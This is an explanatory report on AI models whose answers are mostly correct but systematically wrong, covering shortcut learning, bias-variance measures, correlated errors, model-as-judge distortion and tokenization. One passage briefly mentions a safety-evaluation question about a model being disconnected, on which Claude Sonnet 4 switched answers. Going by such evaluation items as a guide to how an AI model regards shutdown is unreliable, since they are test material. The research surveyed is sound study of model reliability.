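# Mostly correct but systematically wrong answers from AI systems, and the brittle competence behind them

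## What is a mostly correct but systematically wrong answer?

In 2019 the language model BERT was one of the best systems for judging whether one sentence follows from another. But *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reports that BERT labelled "The lawyer called the judge" as following from "The judge called the lawyer", and that it scored 0% on pairs built that way.

An AI system's answers are mostly correct but systematically wrong when it gets most of a task right, but its errors follow a pattern and are ones that a person with the same skill would not usually make. These errors are hard to detect from the overall score because the cases that trigger them are rare in the test.

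### Models, items and accuracy

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next word. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the unevenness of these systems, describes how they are trained. The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should end up with a high probability and "grapes" with a very low one.

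The model writes an answer by repeating this prediction one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The software around it usually picks each token at random, favoring the more probable ones. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

An item is one question or task in a test. A benchmark is a collection of items meant to measure a particular ability. For example, GSM-8K consists of over eight thousand primary-school math word problems. Accuracy is the fraction of items a system gets right, and for most benchmarks it is the only thing anyone measures.

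### Random and systematic error

An accuracy score counts all wrong answers equally. Suppose two models each score 90% on a hundred items. The first has a 10% chance of getting any item wrong, so the items it misses change from run to run. The second misses the same ten items every time, and all ten contain a negation. If each model answers every question three times and we take the majority answer, the first model's accuracy rises to about 97%, assuming its errors are independent, while the second's stays at 90%.

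The first model makes random errors, which vary from one attempt to the next and have no common cause across items. The second makes systematic errors, which recur when someone repeats or rewords the item, or can be predicted from a feature that several items share. Real models make both, and researchers have ways to measure how much each kind contributes to the total error.

"Systematic" can mean three things, though, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

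An error may be *repeatable*, meaning that the same item repeatedly gets the same wrong answer. This is informative for a model that samples its words, but trivial for BERT, because McCoy and colleagues took whichever label the model scored highest, so the same pair of sentences always got the same label.

An error is *predictable* if some feature of an item indicates in advance that the model will fail on it. McCoy and colleagues tested for such errors. They suspected that models followed a crude rule of answering that the second sentence in a pair follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. They wrote templates for sentence pairs, half where the rule gives the right answer and half where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. With two narrower versions of the rule, that made 30,000 pairs. Models were nearly perfect where the rule gives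 the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% where it gives the wrong one, though guessing would have scored 50%. Scores that far below guessing come from following a rule rather than from noise. The rule did not account for every answer, however, since BERT scored 0% when subject and object changed places but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

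Finally, an error may be *shared* by several models. McCoy and colleagues tested four, including one that ignores word order and one that works from a diagram of the sentence's grammar, and all four failed in broadly the same way. Shared errors also occur in ordinary use. In *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) reports that when a software engineer asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, they told him to walk. But models can also appear to share an error because the test is wrong. If a benchmark's answer key has a mistake (a label error), every competent model will "fail" that item in the same way.

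An error can be repeatable without being predictable, or the reverse. A model may always give the same wrong birth date for one obscure composer, but nobody could have predicted that error from a feature of the question. Another model may answer incorrectly on six attempts in ten whenever a question contains a double negative, so its errors are predictable as a group even though no single answer is.

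"Mostly correct" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a model gets most *items* right, as BERT did on the standard test, or that most of *one answer* is right. The Yale Review's essay quotes a word problem to which researchers at Apple had added an irrelevant remark. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190. A solver who subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185, with every other step correct. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse with such remarks than without them.

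### Brittle competence and its neighbours

A system has brittle competence when it does well on the usual form of a task but fails on forms that should be no harder. The phrase is a description rather than a settled technical term, and researchers use "brittle" to mean different things.

*Brittlebench* (2026) uses "brittleness" to mean sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, where a model changes its answer when it should keep it. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) studies nearly the reverse, where the situation in the question changes and the model fails to take the change into account. Across 12 models, the average rate of such failures was 32.4% on safety scenarios and 15.1% on commonsense questions. A model's accuracy on the unchanged questions did not predict how brittle it was, so an ordinary score is not enough to identify a brittle model.

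*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) makes a similar point with a different measure. It compares BERT with the closely related RoBERTa on fourteen tasks. Their average accuracy was nearly identical (0.3099 and 0.3094), but BERT scored higher on a measure of how much a model's predictions depend on the property the task is about (0.381 against 0.334, where a model that relied equally on every property would score about 0.07). The study attributes "partial competence" to both models at naming the category a word belongs to. They should perform well with the right prompt, but may fail if it is paraphrased or uses a plural instead of a singular. Neither model was mostly correct, with accuracies near 31%, so the study is better evidence for the distinction between accuracy and competence than for the full pattern of mostly correct but systematically wrong answers.

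Jagged capability is uneven performance across tasks that people find similarly difficult, while brittle competence is uneven performance within one task. For example, a model is jagged if it writes good code but plays noughts and crosses badly, and brittle if it solves a word problem but fails when someone adds a remark about small kiwis. The distinction depends on how one defines a task, and writers often use "jagged" for both.

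Hallucination overlaps with systematic error, but not every hallucination is systematic. The word's core meaning is invented content, such as a court case that never happened or a confident summary of a book that nobody wrote, though people also use it loosely for any plausible falsehood. The inventions may be random, so that a model asked twice about the same nonexistent book gives two different plots. If the model invents a plot whenever a title sounds plausible, the error is also systematic, even though the plots vary.

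### Where the terms come from

The best-known early case is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in front of audiences in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching its trainer, whose unconscious movements gave the answers away. Hans could get the sums right as long as the trainer knew the answers, so an audience that only counted correct answers could not distinguish reading the trainer from doing arithmetic.

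Machine learning researchers rediscovered the problem under several names, including "Clever Hans effect" and "dataset bias". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped these under the name "shortcuts". A shortcut is a cue or rule that usually gives the right answer but is not what makes the answer right. Under the paper's definition, a shortcut fits the training data and works on new examples drawn in the same way, but fails on examples drawn differently, where the intended rule still works.

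"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned locations instead of shapes. Real cases follow the same pattern. One system detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

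Geirhos and colleagues describe the same pattern in animals and people. Their examples are rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour but were smelling the paint (a story that rests on a personal communication), and a student who learns a chapter by rote and outscores a classmate who understands it. A shortcut is one possible explanation of brittle competence, but the terms are not interchangeable, because a model can fail on an unusual form of a task for other reasons.

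The word "jagged" came from research on office work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues introduced the term in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The frontier divides tasks on which AI helps people from tasks that look about equally hard but on which it hurts them. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the model GPT-4. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster than consultants without it.

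On a business problem chosen to lie outside the frontier, the effect reversed. Of the consultants working alone, 84% reached the correct answer, against 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a prompting overview. Coherence ratings rose across the same three groups, from 5.86 to 6.90 to 7.33, even as accuracy fell. But this was a single task, picked because the researchers expected AI to do badly on it, and the figures describe people using a model, not the model alone. The experiment shows that such tasks exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

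The term "jagged intelligence" followed on 25 July 2024, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, used it on social media to describe models that solve complex mathematical problems but fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. Karpathy contrasted the models with people, in whom, he wrote, many abilities are correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. His examples are now dated, and Metz notes that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 are gone.

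### How a 2026 survey classifies reasoning failures

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) call *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* the first comprehensive survey of the subject. They define a reasoning failure as any response that departs significantly from expected logic, relevance to the context or factual correctness, and they sort failures along two axes.

One axis is the type of reasoning, which can be informal (intuitive and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (concerning the physical world). The other is the type of failure. *Fundamental* failures come from a model's architecture or training and show up almost everywhere. The survey's example is the reversal curse, where a model trained on "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A". *Application-specific* limitations belong to one domain, such as difficulty working out what other people believe. *Robustness*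 issues appear when a harmless change, like reordering the options of a multiple-choice question or renaming the variables in a program, alters the result.

Robustness issues are the closest match in the survey to brittle competence. Song and colleagues describe them as performance that seems adequate but is unstable. Tests of whether a model can track other people's beliefs are one example. GPT-3 largely failed these tests. Later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard versions, but simple changes to the stories still cause errors.

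The categories overlap more than the scheme suggests. "Fundamental" describes where a failure comes from and "robustness" describes how it appears, so one failure can be both, and the survey classifies cognitive biases this way. "Unstable" failures are also not always systematic. A model whose answers change when the options are reordered may tend to pick whichever option comes first, which is a pattern, or its answers may vary at random. The survey's label covers both cases.

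Many of the studies that the survey reviews tested GPT-4 or early reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini, which their developers have since replaced. Song said in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* that making models bigger is unlikely on its own to remove all these failures, a judgement based on past studies rather than a new test. The survey also notes that the literature may over-represent some kinds of failure, and that long interactive exchanges, which are closer to how people actually use these systems, have had too little study.

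## How is a systematic error told apart from a random one?

Suppose two models answer the same ten two-option questions. Model A is right 80% of the time on every question. Model B is always right on eight of them and always wrong on the other two. Both average 80%, but a majority vote over five attempts at each question lifts A to about 94% and leaves B at 80%.

Voting does not fix every error that varies between attempts, though. If a model picks the right option in only 40% of its attempts at a question, a vote of five is right about 32% of the time. The answers vary, but they are biased towards the wrong option, and voting strengthens the bias. Evaluators therefore measure bias and variation separately.

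### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Statisticians call the lean bias and the scatter variance. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far its individual answers spread around that average. If we measure error as a squared distance, the two add up:

error = bias² + variance

This can be applied to a two-option question by writing the model's answer as two numbers, 1 for the option it picked and 0 for the other, and writing the right answer the same way. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two pairs. A right answer has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 2 because both numbers are off by 1. A model that is wrong a fifth of the time therefore has an average error of 0.40.

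Model A's average answer is 0.8 for the right option and 0.2 for the wrong one. Each number is off by 0.2, so the squared bias is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and the remaining 0.32 of the error is variance. Model B has no variance, because it never changes an answer. Its squared bias is 2 on the two questions it always misses and 0 on the other eight, which averages to 0.40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
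| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy after a majority vote of five | about 94% | 80% |
| Squared bias | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.8 | 0 |

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) defines error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, with both variance and error totalled over all the questions in a test. It ranges from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where every error is inconsistent.

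For two-option questions scored as above, the error-incoherence is the chance that the model answers correctly when we pick one of its wrong answers at random and ask that question again. This chance is 80% for A and zero for B.

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one model fixed and asked it the same question many times. For their main multiple-choice results, they asked the commercial models for the probability that each option was correct, and scored them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right one. This score also splits into bias and variance, with Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) replacing squared distance. Squared error gave qualitatively the same results.

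The method assumes the answer key is correct. If a label is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer is marked wrong every time, and its error counts entirely as bias.

### What the Hot Mess study found

In their study, published in January 2026, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of freely downloadable models with up to 32 billion parameters. All are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Newer models have since replaced them.

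GPQA, which has difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge, are both multiple-choice benchmarks. For these, the researchers also varied the worked examples before each question, using ten different sets and taking three answers with each. In a third benchmark, SWE-bench, models repair faults in real software, and the repairs are checked by running tests. A test that fails in all 30 runs adds to the bias, while one that fails in only some runs adds to both bias and variance. On one of the study's AI safety questions, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt, although the researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest.

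Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Their main finding was that errors were more incoherent, meaning they came more from variance, on questions with longer reasoning. This held for all the models and benchmarks they tried.

But models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than the median for that question. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent. They found the same when they split SWE-bench runs by number of actions. Difficulty is therefore not the whole explanation. Long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the inconsistency, though, since a model may also reason for longer on attempts where it is already unsure.

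Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes on each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so the remaining errors became less consistent, though this trend was noisy and did not hold for the Llama 3 models.

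Easy questions matter most for the failures this report covers. A large model makes few mistakes on them, but those mistakes are more likely to recur than a smaller model's, as one would expect of a model that is mostly correct but systematically wrong.

To test how much repetition helps, the researchers also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias did not change. If we averaged five attempts by Model A, its variance would fall from 0.32 to 0.064 and its squared bias would stay at 0.08. Averaging would therefore cut Model A's total error by nearly two thirds and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.44, but it would not reduce Model B's error.

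### Objections to the measure

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high even when a model makes almost no errors. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online critique, gives the example of a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand. That model would count as extremely incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as extremely coherent.

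These are fair descriptions of the measure, and they show why it is of little use without the total error. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, made the same distinction in its defence in an online exchange. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce overall error, but make no meaningful effort to change how that error divides into bias and variance.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the study's experiments are also consistent with other conclusions, focusing on the experiment that groups questions by reasoning length. The comparison of long and short answers to the same question partly answers this objection. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the study's main observation but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

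Much of this dispute is about whether advanced AI is more likely to cause harm by accident or by pursuing the wrong goal. The critics object less to using the decomposition to separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones. This use requires a known right answer to measure bias against. Collecting 30 answers per question gave stable averages over a whole benchmark, but not necessarily stable figures for any single question, so the study is better evidence of how a model tends to fail than of which questions it fails systematically.

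### Why repetition is not enough

Most models can run without sampling, always taking the most probable next token. As with BERT, every error is then repeatable (apart from small technical variations). With a fixed prompt, the error-incoherence is 0 by construction, so running the model 30 times reveals little about it.

The problem remains in a milder form when the model does pick tokens at random. Thirty attempts at one wording show only how the model responds to that wording. Suppose it nearly always fails a question that begins "What is the probability that" and nearly always succeeds when the same question begins "How likely is it that". Thirty attempts at the first version would suggest a systematic error, but thirty at the second would not.

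Evaluators therefore have to vary the wording as well. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) does this for probability judgements, testing whether each of seven current models gives answers to related questions that fit together.

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One source is a newspaper that is either careful or careless, and its past record gives some indication of which. From the information in the prompt, one can work out that the newspaper has a 0.258 probability of being careful. The plant's probability of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closing then has to be:

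0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so the model could not see its other answers. He compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the answer that its other probabilities implied. He measured the gap in log-odds, a scale on which a gap of 0.1 near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap could appear because the model's answers are unstable or because its judgements really conflict. To separate these, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Suppose the gaps for one question are +0.4, +0.5 and +0.6. They average +0.5, and the conflict appears in all three wordings. If the gaps are +0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, they average zero, and the wording explains them entirely. In practice, three wordings are too few for the noise to cancel completely, so Potash estimated how much remained in the averages and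 subtracted it.

The clearest contrast is between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both had an average gap of 0.26, and they varied by similar amounts between wordings (0.53 for GLM and 0.50 for Gemini). But the persistent part was 0.11 for GLM (95% interval 0 to 0.25) and 0.28 for Gemini (0.10 to 0.40). On these estimates, asking several times and averaging the answers should remove most of GLM's inconsistency but leave most of Gemini's. Because the intervals overlap, the study shows that Gemini has persistent inconsistency but not that GLM has less of it.

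DeepSeek V4-Pro is closer to Model B. It was almost exact on most questions and consistently off on a few, and a larger share of its inconsistency was persistent than any other model's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest gaps, below two percentage points on average. Most models' persistent errors also differed in direction from question to question, so no single correction would remove them.

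Potash found no sign that longer reasoning changed the size of the gap when he compared different wordings of the same question. This doesn't contradict the Hot Mess study, which uses "incoherence" to mean that answers vary between attempts. Potash uses the word to mean that a model's answers to different questions contradict one another. They can do so just as much when the model gives the same answers on every attempt.

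The study has weaknesses as a test of systematic error. It used 83 cases per model, and it tried each wording only once, so the noise it attributes to rewording includes any variation that would have occurred with identical wording. The three wordings are also near-synonyms, so a model could pass this test and still fail if someone changed the names in a question or the order of its sentences.

One of Potash's examples also shows that an error can have an obvious cause without being systematic. DeepSeek had to work out how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if charged slowly, given records from two production lines. Technicians had used slow charging more often on the better line, so the correct answer, 0.605, adjusts for the line. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, exactly the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly, so it had evidently skipped the adjustment. But it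 answered the matching question about fast charging correctly, and this was its only mistake of the kind in ten such comparisons.

### What thirty failures out of thirty establish

A model that fails a question 30 times out of 30 may still be able to answer it occasionally. If its true success rate were 9.5%, it would fail all 30 attempts about 5% of the time (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). So 30 straight failures show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the success rate is below about 10%.

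Fewer attempts establish much less. Ten failures in ten attempts show only that the success rate is below about 26%, and three failures in three attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. These figures assume the attempts are independent, and they apply only to the wording and settings the evaluator used.

A short run of failures is even weaker evidence of a systematic error when the question was selected because the model failed it. If a model like A, which is right 80% of the time on every question, answers 1,000 questions three times each, it will miss about eight of them all three times by chance. An evaluator who searches those eight for a common feature is looking for a pattern in random errors. The evaluator can check for this by asking the eight questions again, because A will then get most of them right.

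A system's repeated failure on one question doesn't show how it will do on others. To show that a feature such as negation predicts failure, an evaluator needs many questions with the feature and many without it, and a statistical test (often a mixed-effects model) that accounts for some questions being harder than others.

### Why semantic entropy misses stable errors

A common way to detect unreliable answers without an answer key is semantic entropy. The evaluator asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Entropy then measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups:

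H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and 1 if they are split evenly between two meanings.

High semantic entropy suggests the model may be making its answer up, since an invented detail often changes from one attempt to the next. But the method detects only instability. Model A has an entropy of 0.72 on all ten questions, so the method would flag them all. Model B has an entropy of 0 on the eight questions it always gets right and the two it always gets wrong, so the method would miss its errors.

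Errors like B's occur in practice. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, leaving out the passage they were based on and shuffling the three options every time. On three of the nine, GPT-4o chose the same wrong option in over 99% of its attempts. The entropy of those answers was below 0.1 bits, compared with 1.58 for an even spread over three options. A user who took consistency as a sign of reliability would have trusted these wrong answers.

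Bradley then removed the question as well as the passage, and asked GPT-4o to choose from the options alone. In one case it kept choosing the same option as before, so its guesses were not random. He had shuffled the options, so the option's position could not explain the choice, and GPT-4o was responding to something in its text.

Comparing answers to *different* questions can catch some stable errors that repeating the same question misses. In all seven models in Potash's study, errors tended to be larger when a model's direct answer was further from the one implied by its other answers. Part of this correlation is inevitable, because two answers that disagree cannot both be right. The check fails when a model's answers are all wrong but consistent with each other.

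### Errors that several models share

If one model's stable errors can't be detected from its own answers, a second model can help expose them only if it makes different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for shared errors in three datasets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models answering 14,042, and 20 models rating how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For the multiple-choice questions, they compared pairs of models and counted how often, when both were wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer.

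Among the 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both missed. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Among the 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

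Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Even after allowing for this, pairs of more accurate models had more errors in common. Checking one accurate model's answers against another's is therefore less likely to expose the mistakes it does make.

However, random choice is a low baseline for agreement. Test writers design some wrong options to be tempting, so two people who had never met might choose the same one. Some of the agreement probably comes from what makes the questions hard.

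Some shared errors also come from faulty questions. Bradley examined the results of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with over 12,000 questions, and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. In six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so it makes sense to check the test first when nearly every model fails in the same way.

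Such faults don't justify dismissing all 160 questions. Bradley considers them exceptional, and on most of the questions the models were not close to unanimous. The share choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged fairly evenly from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%.

Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter comparison in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each, and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer. They estimated how much agreement to expect by chance from the answers of the other 36 models. If most models choose the same wrong option, two models both choosing it is little evidence of a connection between them.

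One study tested whether it is possible to predict which models will fail together. The researchers collected the models' answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together, since texts that share many patterns compress well. On all ten benchmarks, models whose texts had less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers. Agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

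The effect is modest (a rank correlation of about −0.22), and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. By contrast, model pairs whose answers to the open-ended prompts differed most in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as the pairs that differed least.

### When the direction of the error is predictable

None of these studies identifies what the shared wrong answers have in common. In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) predicted what such answers would share. Their September 2026 benchmark has 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, written by native speakers to test whether a model understands non-literal language. In one Punjabi item, a parent says that they will bathe in the Ganges once their daughter is married. The phrase expresses relief at having fulfilled a duty, but all the models took it as a travel plan.

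The researchers included a literal interpretation among the wrong options for the multiple-choice questions. If the models erred at random, they would choose the literal option in about a third of their wrong answers. They chose it in 59.1%.

A second task asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the right answer was "contradicts", the models chose "follows" 53.8% of the time and "contradicts" only 23.1% of the time. Here too, they tended to take the first sentence at face value.

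The models also often failed on the same items. Singh and colleagues evaluated five models and counted joint failures for four of them, which all failed on 24.7% of the items in this second task. Some overlap is expected by chance, because even the two strongest models got only 43% and 46% of the items right. If four models each failed 57% of the items independently, all four would fail together on about 11%. The actual figure is more than twice that, though some of the excess must come from items that were harder than others.

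This is good evidence that the error is predictable, and it did not depend on asking the same question repeatedly. It is less clear whether people would make the same error. A native speaker would not, but someone who had learned Punjabi from a textbook might well think the parent was planning a trip. The benchmark is also small, and many of its detailed results are based on only about ten items.

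### Voting across models and models as judges

If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all give the same wrong answers to the same questions, the vote is no better than a single model. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that real models fall somewhere in between, so voting helps less than it would if errors were independent, and models that agree may all be making the same error.

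Voting can even make the results worse. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models read transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and rate the teaching on seven scales. They compared these ratings with trained experts' ratings and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year. The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, and their ratings often went in the opposite direction to the pupils' learning.

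Hardy and Kim then tried combining the models, once by keeping only unanimous verdicts and once by giving more weight to models that did well on benchmarks about teaching. Both methods made the verdicts match pupils' learning less closely. As with the single model that is right 40% of the time, combining answers removes random error but leaves systematic error, which here favoured the wrong verdicts. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the mismatch, which suggests that switching to another model would not have helped much.

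One reason for caution about this result is that the experts had watched videos of the lessons while the models had only transcripts, so the models may have agreed with one another partly because they all lacked the same information. Another is that estimates of a teacher's effect on learning are noisy, particularly for comparison with part of a single lesson.

Developers often use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive, but errors the models share can also distort the grades. Kim and colleagues used the answers of the most accurate model from each company as the answer key for the other models. These judges consistently overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They also underrated more accurate models.

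An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a judge gets 80 questions out of 100 right, and a weaker model gets 70 right, all among the judge's 80, so both miss the other 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 20, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as correct and gives the model a score of 82. A perfect model would score only 80, because it would lose a mark on every question the judge got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against answers known to be correct.

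## Why does a model fail in the same way again and again?

Models that share an error may also share its cause, since they receive text in a similar form, learn from similar web pages and are trained mostly to predict the next word. But different causes can produce similar errors, and it is easier to suggest a cause than to demonstrate it.

The best evidence for why a model repeats an error comes from changing the suspected cause, either in training or inside the finished model, and checking whether the errors change too. Changing only the questions gives weaker evidence. For example, if we find that a model fails whenever a question contains a negation, we can predict its errors without knowing what in the model produces them.

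Researchers have experimentally changed the form in which models receive words, the order of facts in training text, the neurons that do arithmetic, and the sentence patterns that models learn from. The evidence about rare tasks and invented details comes from how models behave. The idea that models improve fastest where a computer can check their answers is still a hypothesis.

### How tokens hide letters

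Even the largest language models used to repeatedly answer that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is that a model never receives the letters. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, a separate program first splits the text into tokens, usually by byte-pair encoding. To build its list of tokens, this method starts with single characters, finds the two that most often appear side by side in a large sample of text, and joins them into a new token. It repeats this until the list reaches the length the developer wants, about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4.

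Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) report in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". Each token reaches the model as a number that doesn't show its letters. Capitals, spaces and punctuation change the split, and the variants of the word listed in the paper use 22 different tokens. The model has to learn the spelling of each token from its training text.

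Splitting a word into tokens does not destroy the information, though. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. "Str" has one, "aw" has none and "berry" has two, which makes three. A model that had learned the count for every token could add them up.

To test whether hiding the letters causes errors, Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of small models on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair also received the spelling of every token, mixed into the numbers that represent it. In the largest pair, with about 0.8 billion parameters, the spelling raised letter-counting accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4%. Only the spelling differed, so hidden letters do cause some counting errors. But the model with the spelling still got nearly three questions in four wrong, and neither model could write a single word backwards.

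*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven finished models, including GPT-4o, for the effect. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time. Success had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05), and correlated more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Tokens had a clearer effect when the models had to locate a letter in a word, and errors became more common as the token containing the letter got longer. But all seven models use tokens, so the study compares different ways of splitting words and can't show how well a model would count without tokens.

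A third study suggests that some models represent the correct count internally but fail to use it when they answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 counting questions whose answers were 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost every question.

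A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers that represent each token. Datta and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the letter count from those numbers. At the last token of the word, the probe was right more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for questions the model got wrong. They also applied the model's final step to earlier layers to see what it would have answered had it stopped there. The wrong answer gained its lead over the right one mostly in the last layer or two.

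This fits with Rabe and colleagues' finding that providing the spelling removed only some of the errors. However, a probe shows only that a classifier can find the count, which the model may not use. Datta and colleagues also intervened by copying activity from one run of a model into another, and found a component in Qwen's last layer that made the right answer less likely. But they did not repair the late layers to see whether the model would then count correctly, and they acknowledge that their tools may miss part of the cause. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any steps.

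Telling a model to spell the word out first, or letting it run code, often helps. Rabe and colleagues report that by January 2026 many models could answer the original "strawberry" question, but recent ones still failed on small variants of it. A developer can train a model on one famous question without teaching it to count letters.

### Why rare tasks and rare answers go wrong

Whether a model miscounts can also depend on the correct answer. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string, but also answered 30 for a string of 29 letters. The number 30 is much more common in ordinary text than 29.

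McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Embers of Autoregression*, where "autoregression" means next-word prediction. They reasoned that a system built to predict likely text would do better when the task is common, when the right answer is likely text, and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text. These factors should not matter for a task with a fixed procedure.

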